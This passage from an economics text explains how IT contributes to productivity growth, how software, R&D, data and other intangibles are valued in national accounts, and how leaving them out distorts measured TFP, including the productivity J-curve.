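Oliner and Sichel (2002), in *Information Technology and Productivity*, extended their figures through 2001, when the expansion ended, and found that their main result held. In the revised figures, which Crafts reproduces, growth in output per hour rose by 0.89 points, from 1.54 per cent a year in 1991–95 to 2.43 per cent in 1996–2001. The use effect of IT rose by 0.56 points and the production effect by 0.36, which together more than account for the increase. TFP growth in other industries, this time including changes in labour composition, fell from 0.61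 to 0.47 points. The new data therefore supported Oliner and Sichel on the importance of IT and Gordon on the lack of a wider revival, although the 2001 recession lowers the 0.47 figure somewhat.

After 2000 the contributions from making and using IT both fell, yet output per hour kept growing quickly for several years, so these contributions cannot explain growth in that period as they did in the late 1990s. Growth slowed after 2004. Byrne and Corrado (2017), in *ICT Prices and ICT Services*, report that output per hour in the whole American economy grew by only about half a per cent a year from 2010 to 2015, the slowest five-year rate since the Second World War. By then, according to official statistics, the prices of IT equipment and software had almost stopped falling relative to other prices.

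The contribution of computers looks less disappointing beside that of steam. In the revised figures, IT added 0.68 percentage points a year to American labour productivity growth in 1974–90, the period that prompted Solow's remark, while steam never added more than 0.41 points a year in Britain. Crafts suggests that the real paradox may be how much people expected of computers. The comparison somewhat overstates computers' advantage, since quality-adjusted prices account for a little under 0.2 of the 0.68 points.

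### How one fast-improving industry raises growth elsewhere

So far the production and use effects have been calculated separately, but the first largely causes the second. Firms bought so many computers in the late 1990s because computer makers kept getting better at making them and prices kept falling. The economist Nicholas Oulton published a model of this link in 2012, and Byrne and Corrado later extended the model.

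The model divides the economy into a technology sector and everything else. Both sectors use labour and capital in the same proportions and pay the same prices for them. They differ only in TFP, which grows *g* percentage points a year faster in the technology sector. The long-run result follows in four steps.

1. Costs per unit fall by *g* per cent a year in the technology sector relative to the other sector. Competition makes prices follow costs, so the technology's relative price also falls by *g* per cent a year.
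2. In the long run, firms spend a constant share of their income on the technology. Because it keeps getting cheaper, the quantity they own grows *g* points faster than the output of the other sector. If output per hour there grows at a rate *y*, technology capital per hour grows at *y* + *g*, while other capital per hour grows at *y*.
3. Write *a* for TFP growth in the other sector, and sT, sO and sL for the income shares of technology capital, other capital and labour. The growth accounting equation for that sector is *y* = *a* + sO × *y* + sT × (*y* + *g*). Since the three shares add up to one, this gives *y* = (*a* + sT × *g*) ÷ sL.
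4. Output per hour in the technology sector grows at *y* + *g*. If the sector produces a share *w* of the economy's final output, output per hour in the whole economy grows at *y* + *w* × *g*.

The technology sector's faster TFP growth therefore adds

(sT ÷ sL + w) × g

to growth in output per hour. The first term is the use effect and the second the production effect. Dividing by labour's share allows for further investment: as cheaper technology raises output, firms invest part of the gain in more capital of both kinds, which raises output again.

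For example, suppose labour earns 60 per cent of income, technology capital 6 per cent and other capital 34 per cent. The technology sector produces 5 per cent of final output. Its TFP grows by 6.6 per cent a year, while TFP elsewhere grows by 0.6 per cent, so *g* is 6. Output per hour grows by (0.6 + 0.06 × 6) ÷ 0.6 = 1.6 per cent a year outside the technology sector, and by 1.6 + 0.05 × 6 = 1.9 per cent in the whole economy. If the technology sector had improved no faster than the rest, growth would have been 1.0 per cent.

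Ordinary growth accounting gives a somewhat different answer for the same economy. Technology capital per hour grows by 1.6 + 6 = 7.6 per cent a year, so the two calculations are:

| Percentage points a year | Growth accounting | Oulton's formula |
|---|---|---|
| Production effect | 0.05 × 6.6 = 0.33 | 0.05 × 6 = 0.30 |
| Use effect | 0.06 × 7.6 = 0.46 | (0.06 ÷ 0.60) × 6 = 0.60 |
| **Total** | **0.79** | **0.90** |

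Growth accounting credits a technology with the contribution of its own capital and with all the TFP growth of the producers of that technology. Oulton's formula credits it only with the gains from improving faster than everything else, but counts among those gains the extra buildings and ordinary machines that firms buy because they have become richer.

A country that imports all its computers still gets the use effect, because it can buy them with fewer and fewer of its own exports. But when the technology's relative price stops falling, *g* is zero and the extra growth disappears, even if firms continue to spend heavily on it. Going by official prices for the years after 2004, this had nearly happened to IT in the United States. Byrne and Corrado argue that the official indexes missed much of the fall in prices. Using their own indexes and including cloud computing and related services,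 they estimate that IT could add as much as 1.4 percentage points a year to American labour productivity growth, with about a quarter of that coming from those services. This long-run projection depends on prices continuing to fall and on the simplifying assumption that the two sectors differ only in TFP.

### What would have happened without the technology?

Growth accounting can attribute more growth to a technology than would have been lost without it. If it attributes 0.5 percentage points of growth to computers, but firms without computers would have spent some of the money on other equipment that added 0.3 points, computers made a difference of only 0.2 points. Likewise, British mill owners without steam engines in 1830 could have built more water wheels, though at a higher cost as the best sites filled up.

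Growth accounting can also understate a technology's contribution. A railway may lead someone to build a warehouse beside the line, but growth accounting credits the warehouse to other capital. It also counts spillovers in the TFP growth of other industries, without identifying them as the result of steam or computers. Crafts thinks that spillovers from steam were negligible before 1850, since inventors had developed the main advances in textile machinery for other sources of power. These spillovers may have been much larger later in the century, when more efficient engines with a steadier motion helped manufacturers to concentrate in cities and cheaper steamships encouraged countries to specialise.

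Oliner and Sichel acknowledge that their method identifies only the "proximate sources" of growth. It shows that firms bought more computers and that computer makers became more efficient, but it does not explain the inventions behind either change. Crafts writes that estimating how much a technology raised productivity growth would require a model of the other capital that firms would have accumulated without it.

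## How are software and other intangibles valued?

Growth accounting credits a technology with growth in proportion to the capital that firms own in it. Statisticians can value a steam engine or a computer from its purchase price, but a program that a company's own staff write for internal use has no sale price. To include software, research, brands and other intangible capital, statisticians have to decide which spending creates an asset and how to value that asset.

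### Which spending counts as investment

In papers published in 2005 and 2009, the economists Carol Corrado, Charles Hulten and Daniel Sichel proposed a test from economic theory, under which spending is investment if it uses resources now to raise output later. This test applies to methods as well as machines, and is close to the broad definition of investment that Abramovitz wanted in 1956.

A hotel chain might spend money on laundry, a booking system, a course for receptionists and two advertising campaigns. The laundry bill is a running cost because clean sheets are used up within days. The booking system is an investment, and so is the course if the receptionists will use what they learn for several years. A campaign that makes travellers recognise the chain's name for years is also an investment, but one that advertises next weekend's discount is a running cost.

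Corrado, Hulten and Sichel sorted the spending that passes this test into three categories: computerised information, innovative property and economic competencies. Economic competencies are a firm's brands, skills and ways of organising work. The UK government's *Data investment in the UK, 2024* (2026) shows that national accounts cover only some of this spending.

| Group | In national accounts | Left out |
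|---|---|---|
| Computerised information | Software, databases | Raw data |
| Innovative property | Research and development (R&D), mineral exploration, artistic and literary originals | Industrial design, new financial products |
| Economic competencies | None | Brands and market research, business processes and organisation, training by employers |

*World Intangible Investment Highlights* (2026), a report by WIPO, the UN agency for intellectual property, uses the same framework and estimates that official accounts omit more than 60 per cent of intangible investment.

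The omissions stem from problems of ownership and measurement. A trained receptionist can take her skills to a rival hotel, so it is unclear whether her employer owns them. Managers develop new ways of working alongside their other duties, and invoices and job titles don't show how much of their time went into something lasting. A wider definition of investment fits the theory better but relies more on guesses.

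### How software and R&D entered the American accounts

Until 1999, the US national accounts counted software as investment if it came installed on a new computer, but as a running cost if a firm bought it separately. This mattered less when most programs came with the machine. The spread of personal computers led firms to buy more of their software separately, so a growing part of their software spending was left out of measured investment (St. Louis Fed, 1999).

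The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the accounts, changed the rule in October 1999 to count packaged software, custom software written by outside contractors, and own-account software, which an organisation writes for its own use. It still excluded repairs to existing programs, including fixes for the "Y2K" date problem.

Counting software as investment raised GDP. When a company bought a $50,000 program under the old rule, statisticians subtracted the $50,000 from the company's output as an input used up in production. Under the new rule they subtract nothing, so GDP is $50,000 higher. If the company's own staff write the program, statisticians add $50,000 to its output, as though the company had sold the program to itself. Government software was already in GDP as public consumption, so reclassifying it as investment adds only its yearly depreciation, which statisticians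 use as the value of the services the software provides.

BEA's *Recognition of Business and Government Expenditures for Software as Investment* puts software investment at $159 billion in 1998, of which 26 per cent was packaged, 40 per cent custom and 34 per cent own-account software. Software accounted for 0.15 to 0.20 percentage points of annual growth in real GDP in 1989–98. It made up 8.5 per cent of private fixed investment in 1998 but only 1.2 per cent of the private capital stock, because firms replace programs much sooner than buildings.

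R&D took longer to enter the main accounts. BEA's *The Evolving Treatment of R&D in the U.S. National Economic Accounts* (2020) dates the first set of estimates to 1994, a separate "satellite" account to 2006, and inclusion in the main accounts to 2013. Before 2013, according to the National Science Board's *R&D in the U.S. National Income and Product Accounts* (2018), statisticians recorded companies' R&D as a running cost and R&D by government and non-profit bodies as consumption. The 2013 revision grouped R&D, software and artistic originals in a new category called intellectual property products.

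### From payroll to capital stock

BEA starts from what sellers receive when it values packaged and custom software. It values own-account software, such as a route-planning program that a delivery company writes for itself, by adding up what the work cost.

The company employs ten programmers at $100,000 a year each. They spend part of their time writing new programs or substantially improving old ones, and the rest on repairs, meetings and helping colleagues. BEA assumes that the first kind of work takes half of programmers' time. It takes the wages for that half and adds non-wage staff costs, such as pension contributions, and the cost of power, rent, materials and administration. These additional costs averaged slightly more than half of the total cost in BEA's figures, and are exactly half in this example.

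| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| Wages of ten programmers | $1,000,000 |
| Half of their time on lasting work | $500,000 |
| Add 20 per cent for non-wage staff costs | $600,000 |
| Add an equal amount for overheads and other inputs | $1,200,000 |

So the company invests $1.2 million a year. If next year pay and other costs rise by 4 per cent and the programmers do the same work, spending will be $1,248,000. Dividing that by a price index of 1.04 gives real investment of $1.2 million, the same as this year.

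When BEA first valued own-account software, it left out the computers and offices that programmers use, except for their depreciation, which it included in overheads. BEA's *Improved Estimates of the National Income and Product Accounts* (2018) reports that it has since added the value of the services of this capital for both own-account software and R&D.

The last step is to turn yearly investment into a stock with the perpetual inventory method, which needs a depreciation rate. Software loses value when the business changes, when the machines it runs on go out of use or when a better program becomes available, rather than through wear, and no one observes this loss directly. BEA assumed that own-account and custom software lasts five years and packaged software three. It based these service lives on indirect evidence from computer spending, an informal survey of businesses and the lives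 allowed in tax law. It divides 1.65 by the service life to get the depreciation rate, which is 33 per cent a year for a five-year life and 55 per cent for a three-year life.

If the delivery company invests the same amount every year, its stock levels off at that amount divided by the depreciation rate, which is $3.6 million at a rate of one-third.

### How far the assumptions move the answer

The 50 per cent time share has a weak basis. BEA's evidence was a private study of 487 business organisations, reported by the software engineer Barry Boehm, in which new development took up 43 per cent of the effort. Adding the kinds of improvement that BEA counts as investment brought the figure to 62 per cent. But the study dated from the mainframe era, and BEA had heard that programmers were spending less time on new software as firms bought more of it ready-made. It settled on 50 per cent, which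 it called "plausible-but-arbitrary".

British evidence raises more doubt. The occupational tables in the UK government's report show programmers spending 50 per cent of their time on software under the conventional assumption, but only 9 per cent in a 2022–23 survey of businesses. The survey figure is the same for programmers, web designers and IT managers, so it is an average for a broad group and surely too low for programmers. The same workers reported spending another 42 per cent of their time creating and analysing data. They may spend about half their time on lasting digital assets, as BEA assumed, but much less on software.

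| Share of time on lasting software | Investment a year | Stock with 33% depreciation | Stock with 55% depreciation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62% | $1.49 million | $4.46 million | $2.71 million |
| 50% | $1.20 million | $3.60 million | $2.18 million |
| 9% | $0.22 million | $0.65 million | $0.39 million |

The same ten programmers on the same pay can therefore produce a capital stock of $4.5 million or $0.4 million.

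The depreciation rate affects growth accounting less than it affects these stocks, because assets that lose value quickly have a higher user cost. With the 7 per cent return and 2 per cent fall in price used earlier for the publisher's software, the user cost is 42 cents per dollar at 33 per cent depreciation and 64 cents at 55 per cent. Multiplying by the stocks in the middle row gives capital services worth $1.52 million and $1.40 million a year. At the higher rate, the stock is 39 per cent smaller, but its services are worth only 8 per cent less. An error in the time share is not offset in this way, because halving the time share also halves investment, the stock and the value of its services.

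The depreciation rate does affect how quickly measured capital responds to spending. If the company doubles its software spending, its software stock grows by 33 per cent in the first year at the lower rate and by 55 per cent at the higher one. If an analyst assumes that software lasts longer than it does, a software boom will add to measured capital too slowly at first and for too many years.

### Why valuing software at cost hides productivity gains

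Packaged software has a market price, which competition should lower if programmers become more productive. Software that a firm writes for its own use, called own-account software, has no such price, so BEA at first used an index of pay and other input costs and assumed that programmers' productivity never changed.

Suppose the delivery company's programmers get a tool that lets them write twice as much good software in a day. If all ten stay, the company gets twice as much software, but recorded real investment does not change because the company still spends $1.2 million and pay rates are the same. If it instead keeps five programmers and gets the same amount of software as before, recorded investment falls by half. In both cases, measured software output changes in exact proportion to the inputs, so TFP growth in writing own-account software is zero by construction.

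The UK government's report warns that, in its own estimates of data investment, automation and AI would reduce the recorded value because they reduce the cost of that investment. Similarly, a country whose firms adopted good coding tools could appear to be investing less in software.

BEA has since added a productivity adjustment to its software price index and proposes a similar one for data, described by Santiago Calderón (2026) in *Toward Economics Statistics On*. BEA takes the growth of input costs and subtracts average TFP growth over five years in the data processing and computer programming industries. If input costs rise by 4 per cent and TFP in those industries has been growing by 3 per cent, the price index rises by only 1 per cent. Spending growth of 6 per cent then counts as real growth of about 5 per cent rather than 2. The adjustment assumes that an in-house team at a bank or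 a hospital raises its productivity as fast as specialist firms do.

Valuing software at cost also ignores how useful it turns out to be. A program that transforms the business and one that staff abandon after a month have the same recorded value if they took the same number of hours. The usual defence is that firms would not keep spending more on such projects than they expect to gain, so successes and failures roughly balance across an economy. This defence is weaker during an investment bubble, when most firms may be too optimistic at once, and for public bodies, which face no competitive market and often seek benefits that have no price.

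### Why American and European software figures differ

A company that develops an accounting program to sell to thousands of customers is both doing R&D on a new product and writing software. The wages it pays for this work could be counted as either, so statisticians have to choose one to avoid counting them twice.

In the United States, BEA (2018) moved the cost of developing such software originals from own-account software to R&D. American companies already report this work in the R&D spending surveys that BEA uses to estimate R&D capital. Bontadini and colleagues explain that European accounts record these costs as software.

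If an American company and an identical European one each spend $60 million developing programs for sale and $40 million on systems for their own use, American accounts will record $40 million of software investment and $60 million of R&D, while European accounts will record $100 million of software investment and no R&D. Comparing only software will make the European company appear to invest two and a half times as much, and comparing only R&D will make it appear to do no research.

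Bontadini and colleagues estimate that software accounted for 45 per cent of American business R&D spending in 2022. For the United States, they add this R&D to ordinary software to get a broader measure of software capital. They could not separate out software R&D for Europe without help from national statistical offices, so in their comparison between countries the European figures include it and the American ones do not. This makes European software investment look higher than it would under the American definition.

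It also complicates comparisons over time. In 2000, when Oliner and Sichel calculated software's contribution, BEA's own-account estimates were designed to include software R&D. Comparing their results with today's official software category would understate how much software has grown. Adding software and R&D together avoids this problem, but the total then combines software such as route planners with R&D on new medicines.

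### Data as an asset

A hotel uses its booking records to assign rooms each night. If it also stores them and uses them for years to predict demand, they function as capital. The 2008 System of National Accounts (SNA), the international rules for compiling GDP, treated such data differently depending on whether a firm developed a database for its own use or for sale. The 2025 SNA treats data as an asset in both cases.

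To count as an asset, data must be useful in production for more than a year. They must also be digital, according to the UN Statistics Division's draft handbook, so a paper archive counts only once someone digitises it. Records that are by-products of daily business, such as payrolls and sales receipts, count only if the firm deliberately keeps or organises them for another purpose. Analysing data uses the asset but does not add to it.

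The new rules put data and databases into one category, because the same people tend to produce both and statisticians would struggle to separate them. A draft cited by the IMF recommends valuing data that organisations make for themselves at cost and data for sale at market price. The UN Statistics Division has set 2029–30 as the target for all countries to adopt the 2025 SNA, and *Implementing the updated 2025 SNA / BPM7* (Sanchez-Munez, January 2026) repeated that target. Official GDP will therefore leave out most data investment for several more years.

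BEA has published trial estimates of investment in own-account data. According to Santiago Calderón, it identified occupations likely to create lasting data and used online job advertisements to estimate how far each is involved in that work. The rate is 90 per cent for data-entry workers, 60 per cent for database administrators, 30 per cent for accountants and 10 per cent for software developers. BEA applies these rates to pay and adds other costs, as it does for software. It estimates that American investment in own-account data rose from $205 billion in 1997 to $875 billion in 2024, or about 3 per cent of GDP. Including this investment in GDP would have raised annual GDP growth by an average of 0.07 percentage points from 2002 to 2024.

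The rates measure the share of advertisements that mention a relevant skill, not the share of time that people spend using it. An employer may ask every applicant for database skills but need them only one afternoon a week.

Bontadini and colleagues used a British survey that asked around 400 firms directly about time use to estimate that data investment was about 10 per cent of value added in the market sector, against about 4 per cent for software. Data investment would then be more than twice software investment, yet national accounts record little of it. They also cite a study based on occupations that estimated data investment in 2023 at 9 per cent in the United Kingdom and 8 per cent in the European Union.

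These British figures are about three times the American one, but the two are not directly comparable as measures of how much data firms collect. The British survey included "data intelligence", the analysis that turns a database into a forecast or a recommendation, whereas BEA excludes analysis and any data created during R&D. The British figures are also shares of the market sector, while the American one is a share of the whole economy.

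### Counting the same work twice

A supermarket pays an analyst £50,000 a year to build a database of loyalty-card purchases and work out which customers might buy a new range of meals. One statistician could count the salary as investment in data, another as market research and a third as product development. Adding their estimates together would count the same £50,000 three times and record £150,000 of capital.

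Such overlap appears to be common in the British totals. According to Bontadini and colleagues, intangible investment in the United Kingdom totals 15 per cent of market-sector value added in the best-known database of intangibles. If the 10 per cent for data and the 4 per cent for software were separate from each other and from all other intangibles, only 1 per cent would be left for R&D, design, brands, training and organisation, which is far too little. Much of the spending on data must already be counted under other intangibles.

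BEA deals with overlap by reducing the involvement rates. If 40 per cent of an occupation's work creates data but 20 per cent of its members mainly do R&D, the rate falls to 0.4 × (1 − 0.2), or 32 per cent. BEA makes a similar reduction for software. The method assumes that people who do R&D are as likely as their colleagues to create data. If the researchers create most of the data, the correction is too small.

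The UK government's report instead uses a wider definition of data investment, which includes all R&D, purchased software, mineral exploration and artistic originals, as well as the time that staff spend creating and analysing data. To limit double counting, it leaves out the in-house software recorded in the national accounts and the time of R&D staff in the research industry. The total for 2024 is £287–303 billion, or 11–12 per cent of value added in the whole economy. In the creative industries, data investment was at least 65 per cent of value added in 2023, partly because the definition counts films and books as data. The report applies answers from the 2022–23 survey to every year back to 2009, so its upper estimates cannot show whether people in a given job now spend more of their time on data.

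### What share prices can reveal

Instead of adding up wages, economists can estimate the value of a company's unrecorded intangibles by taking the market value of its shares and debt and subtracting the replacement cost of its buildings, machines and other recorded assets. In 2001 Robert Hall used American share prices in this way to infer how much capital companies had accumulated.

If a mattress maker has a market value of $500 million and recorded assets worth $200 million, the method values its brand, designs, software and organisation at the remaining $300 million. Unlike a sum of costs, this estimate reflects whether the designs succeeded, and it includes assets that statisticians have not listed.

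The remainder measures intangible capital only if nothing else makes the company valuable. Suppose investors expect the mattress maker to earn $40 million a year for ever and require a return of 8 per cent. They would value the company at $40 million ÷ 0.08 = $500 million. If $10 million of the yearly profit comes from having no nearby competitor, then $125 million of that value comes from market power, and the intangibles are worth $175 million rather than $300 million. Hall's 2001 calculation assumed that companies earned no monopoly profit, but he later estimated that prices were well above marginal cost in many industries.

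Changes in investors' expectations also distort the estimate. If investors begin to demand a return of 10 per cent instead of 8, the company's value falls to $400 million, and the implied value of its intangibles drops from $300 million to $200 million, even though its software and staff have not changed. In a boom the estimate is too high, since investors may pay for profits from products that the company has not yet developed.

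Share prices are also available only for companies with traded shares, and they give one total for the whole company, while growth accounting needs investment, prices and depreciation for each type of asset. For these reasons, official statisticians value intangibles that companies produce for their own use at cost, and economists mostly use market values to check whether cost-based estimates have missed something large.

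### The size of intangible investment

Most comparisons between countries use *EUKLEMS & INTANProd*, a database run by Luiss University in Rome. It combines industry accounts of output, capital, labour, energy, materials and services with estimates of the intangibles that official accounts leave out. It covers European countries and the United States, among others, and includes growth accounts calculated with harmonised capital stocks. The 2025 release revises the estimates of industrial design, organisational capital, brands and training, and gives separate figures for 13 manufacturing industries.

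The 15 per cent estimate for the United Kingdom comes from this database. Across countries, Bontadini and colleagues put intangible investment at about 10 to 15 per cent of GDP. Recording more investment also raises value added, so the investment rate should be calculated using corrected value added. For example, if an economy has official value added of $91 billion and intangible investment of $15 billion, $9 billion of it unrecorded, then corrected value added is $100 billion and the investment rate is 15 per cent. Dividing by the official figure would give 16.5 per cent.

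The 2025 release of the database ends in 2021, before most firms had begun to use generative AI. A related project, Global INTAN-Invest, takes its baseline from the database and extends it with quarterly estimates (Corrado, 2025). According to WIPO, the project's July 2026 release runs to 2025 and covers 34 economies, including Brazil, India, Japan and the Philippines, though some have data for fewer assets and years.

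## What happens to measured productivity when intangibles are left out?

When national accounts leave out an intangible asset, they undercount output in the year a firm makes the asset and undercount input in every year the firm uses it. Missing output makes TFP look too low, and missing input makes it look too high. Which error is larger depends on whether firms are mostly building the asset or mostly using it.

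### Missing output and missing input

To capitalise an intangible, a statistician moves the spending on it from running costs to investment. *Intangible Capital and U.S. Economic Growth* (Corrado, Hulten and Sichel, 2009) does this for American non-farm business. Without intangibles, output averaged $7.7 trillion a year in 2000–03. Adding $1.2 trillion of investment in software, research, brands, training and organisation raised it to $8.9 trillion. Income rose by the same amount, because firms had been subtracting this spending from their profits. Employees' pay stayed at $4.9 trillion, so labour's share of income fell from 70 to 60 per cent, and intangible capital earned 15 per cent of income.

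The error in TFP growth follows from the same changes. Let Y be recorded value added, N the unrecorded investment, R the stock that this investment builds up, and θ N's share of the corrected total, Y + N.

1. Corrected output grows by (1 − θ) × growth of Y + θ × growth of N.
2. Corrected input includes the services of R. In the simplest case, the stock earns as much each year as firms invest in it, so its weight is also θ. The weights of labour and recorded capital shrink to (1 − θ) times their old values. Corrected input then grows by (1 − θ) × growth of recorded inputs + θ × growth of R.
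3. Subtracting input growth from output growth gives

true TFP growth = (1 − θ) × measured TFP growth + θ × (growth of N − growth of R)

The error is therefore

measured − true = θ × [measured TFP growth − (growth of N − growth of R)]

Suppose unrecorded investment is 10 per cent of corrected value added and measured TFP grows by 1 per cent a year. The error then depends on how fast investment grows compared with the stock:

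| Growth of investment (N), per cent | Growth of stock (R), per cent | Measured TFP growth | True TFP growth | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 5 | 1.0 | 1.9 | −0.9 |
| 6 | 5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.0 | 0.9 | +0.1 |
| 2 | 8 | 1.0 | 0.3 | +0.7 |

When intangibles are left out, measured TFP growth is too low if intangible investment grows faster than the intangible capital stock by more than the rate of measured TFP growth. It is accurate if the difference between the two growth rates equals measured TFP growth, and too high if the difference is smaller or negative.

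If intangible investment and the intangible capital stock grow at the same rate, leaving them out causes a small error. When they are included, the extra output and extra input cancel, but the old residual is divided by a larger total output, so true TFP growth is 0.9 per cent rather than the measured 1.0. Corrado and colleagues obtain the same result for an economy in steady growth.

### A worked example of the J-curve

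Suppose a garden supplier takes orders by post and telephone and wants to take them online. It keeps the same staff and equipment, but each year some of the staff stop filling orders to work on training and on redesigning how the company works. The company already has $10 million of this know-how, which loses 40 per cent of its value a year, so it has been investing $4 million a year to maintain it. The know-how earns $5 million a year, or 5 per cent of total output, which covers the $4 million loss and gives a 10 per cent return.

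In year 1 the company doubles the investment to $8 million and holds it there. New know-how becomes useful the year after the staff create it. True TFP grows by 1 per cent a year throughout.

| $ million at fixed prices | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Know-how at start of year | 10.0 | 10.0 | 14.0 | 16.4 | 17.8 |
| Unrecorded investment | 4.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
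| Total output | 100.0 | 101.0 | 103.7 | 105.6 | 107.1 |
| Recorded output | 96.0 | 93.0 | 95.7 | 97.6 | 99.1 |
| **True TFP growth, per cent** | | **1.0** | **1.0** | **1.0** | **1.0** |
| **Measured TFP growth, per cent** | | **−3.1** | **+2.9** | **+2.0** | **+1.5** |

In year 1, intangible investment doubles while the stock in use stays the same. Recorded output falls because people who used to fill orders are now doing work that is not counted as output, and measured TFP falls by 3.1 per cent. From year 2, investment is level but the stock keeps growing. The extra know-how raises sales but is not counted as an input, so measured TFP grows faster than true TFP. It does not catch up with the true level until year 8.

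In *The Productivity J-Curve*, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) named this pattern after the letter J because the error first dips and then rises. They expect it to follow the arrival of a general purpose technology, such as electricity or computing. Most industries can use such a technology, and it keeps improving and leads to further inventions. Its full benefits come only after firms have retrained staff and redesigned their work, and the accounts don't count most of that spending as investment.

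### American growth with and without intangibles

Corrado and colleagues estimated how much omitting intangibles changed measured American growth by treating each intangible on their list as capital. Their baseline accounts exclude even software.

| Percentage points a year | 1973–95, without intangibles | 1973–95, with intangibles | 1995–2003, without intangibles | 1995–2003, with intangibles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
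| Tangible capital per hour | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.98 | 0.85 |
| Intangible capital per hour | none | 0.43 | none | 0.84 |
| Labour composition | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| TFP | 0.48 | 0.41 | 1.42 | 1.08 |
| **Growth in output per hour, per cent** | **1.36** | **1.63** | **2.78** | **3.09** |
| **TFP as a share of that growth** | **35%** | **25%** | **51%** | **35%** |

Measured output per hour grows faster when intangibles are counted, because investment in them grew faster than other output. Counting them also lowers measured TFP growth in both periods and makes capital, rather than TFP, the largest source of growth after 1995. Growth in output per hour rises by about 1.4 points between the two periods either way, but TFP accounts for two-thirds of that increase without intangibles and less than half with them.

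Software and firm-specific resources (Corrado and colleagues' term for training and organisation) each contributed 0.27 points a year after 1995, compared with only 0.08 for scientific R&D. American accounts now include software and R&D, but nearly 60 per cent of the contribution of intangibles in 1995–2003 came from assets they still leave out.

These estimates depend on some rough assumptions. Corrado and colleagues had little evidence on how long intangibles last, and chose depreciation rates of 20 per cent for R&D, 40 per cent for firm-specific resources and 60 per cent for brands. They also assumed that every asset earns the same rate of return. Economists who follow Joseph Schumpeter would dispute this, since they think firms innovate hoping for unusually large profits. If intangibles earned more than buildings and machines, their weight in the calculation should be larger and TFP growth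 lower still.

### Inferring hidden investment from share prices

Counting intangibles lowered TFP growth in Corrado and colleagues' accounts, whereas Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that official figures have understated it. Both results are consistent with the error formula. With θ at about 13 per cent, TFP growth of 1.42 per cent would fall to about 1.2 even if intangible investment and the intangible stock had grown equally fast. The further fall to 1.08 suggests that investment grew a little more slowly than the stock in 1995–2003, a period that included the slump in technology spending after the boom. Brynjolfsson and colleagues study a much longer period. They also look for assets that have not been itemised, so they cannot add up the spending and have to infer it from companies' market values.

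Suppose a company buys $1 million of computers and spends another $1 million teaching its staff to use them. Only the computers appear on its balance sheet. If investors expect both to pay off, the company's market value rises by $2 million, or two dollars for each dollar of computers recorded. An economist who sees only the computers and the market value can infer that the company has $1 million of unrecorded assets. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call such assets intangible correlates because firms acquire them along with assets that the accounts record.

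The estimate takes four steps:

1. Compare companies' market value, meaning shares plus debt, with their recorded assets. The result is a multiplier, the market value that goes with each dollar of a given asset.
2. Subtract one from the multiplier. The remainder is hidden investment per recorded dollar, including any cost of disruption while the firm installs the asset.
3. Multiply the remainder by the whole economy's recorded investment in that asset each year.
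4. Use the result to correct TFP growth each year, and add up the corrections to find how far the official level of TFP is from the true one.

In an earlier version of the paper, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018) could estimate the multiplier for R&D directly, using records of American listed companies from 1961 to 2017. A dollar of ordinary assets was associated with almost exactly one dollar of market value, and a dollar of R&D with $1.90 to $3.00, depending on what else the comparison held constant.

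They had no company-level data on software and hardware, so they relied on a 2002 study by Brynjolfsson, Lorin Hitt and Shinkyu Yang, which found that each dollar of computer capital was associated with about $12 of market value. The standard error was $4, so the true figure could easily be $5 or $19. Their main calculation uses $10, which implies $9 of hidden investment for every recorded dollar. Syverson's slides on the work, *The Productivity J-Curve* (2022), give separate results for each asset.

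| Asset | Market value per recorded dollar | Corrected TFP level compared with official level, 2016 | Recent error in TFP growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| R&D | About $2, estimated | Small difference | Close to zero |
| Computer hardware | $10, assumed | 3.7% higher | Growth overstated |
| Software | $10, assumed | 12.4% higher | Unclear whether the understatement has ended |

Software accounts for most of the correction to measured productivity. R&D has a substantial multiplier but changes the measurement little, because American firms have invested in R&D at a stable rate for decades, so the hidden investment grows about as fast as the hidden stock. Hardware spending took off later and has since slowed relative to the stock, so the later phase of its J-curve has begun.

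In the published paper, the combined correction for hardware and software puts TFP 15.9 per cent above its official level at the end of 2017. The gap built up over almost 50 years, an average of about 0.3 percentage points a year.

### Is the effect mainly American?

Bounfour, Edamura and colleagues (2026), in *The Productivity J-Curve from an International Perspective*, applied the method to listed companies in France, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States from 2006 to 2020. Unlike Brynjolfsson and colleagues, they estimated multipliers for software as well as R&D. They added a third asset, organisational capital, which they built up from part of companies' selling and administrative costs.

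They find a large effect only in the United States. Correcting for software raises American TFP growth by as much as 1.4 percentage points in a single year, twice the largest software correction that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found after 2006. The correction for all three assets reaches 1.6 points in 2019. R&D alone never accounts for more than 0.4 points.

In Germany and the United Kingdom, the correction for software stays below 0.4 points in most years, and in France and Japan it is close to zero. The clearest J-curve is for British organisational capital, where official figures understate TFP growth by up to 0.8 points and then overstate it after 2018. Bounfour and colleagues suggest that European and Japanese firms have been reluctant to reorganise, and that they use software American firms paid to develop. If so, American TFP growth has been further ahead of Europe's and Japan's than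 official figures show.

Company accounts rarely give a figure for software, so Bounfour and colleagues estimated it by multiplying each company's total assets by the average share of software in its industry's assets. They then added an estimate of software subscriptions based on a Japanese survey. Two companies in the same industry with equal total assets therefore get much the same software stock, even if one uses software heavily and the other hardly at all.

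In some countries the market appeared to value a dollar of software or R&D at less than a dollar, which would imply negative hidden investment. Bounfour and colleagues treated these results as anomalies and replaced them with the average for all five countries. They report that assuming no hidden investment in these cases leads to the same conclusions. They also find it puzzling that France shows little sign of a J-curve, even though it invests about as much in recorded and estimated intangibles as the United States, at 16 per cent of value added.

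Economists can measure intangibles from companies' purchases, without using share prices. *Unveiling the J-curve* (Bijnens, Konings and Putseys, 2025) used records of transactions between Belgian businesses to identify spending on software, R&D, design, training and organisation. Companies tend to spend on these in bursts, so Bijnens and colleagues could follow productivity after each burst. Conventional measures understated TFP by about 3 per cent over seven years, a large error in a sample where measured TFP grew by about 1 per cent a year.

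The Belgian result seems to conflict with the small European effects that Bounfour and colleagues found, but the two studies cover different companies. The Belgian error was largest among small and young firms, which seldom have listed shares. The Belgian result also describes what happens to a company after a burst of spending. If companies have their bursts in different years, one company's understatement can partly offset another's overstatement in the national total.

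### Do market values measure investment?

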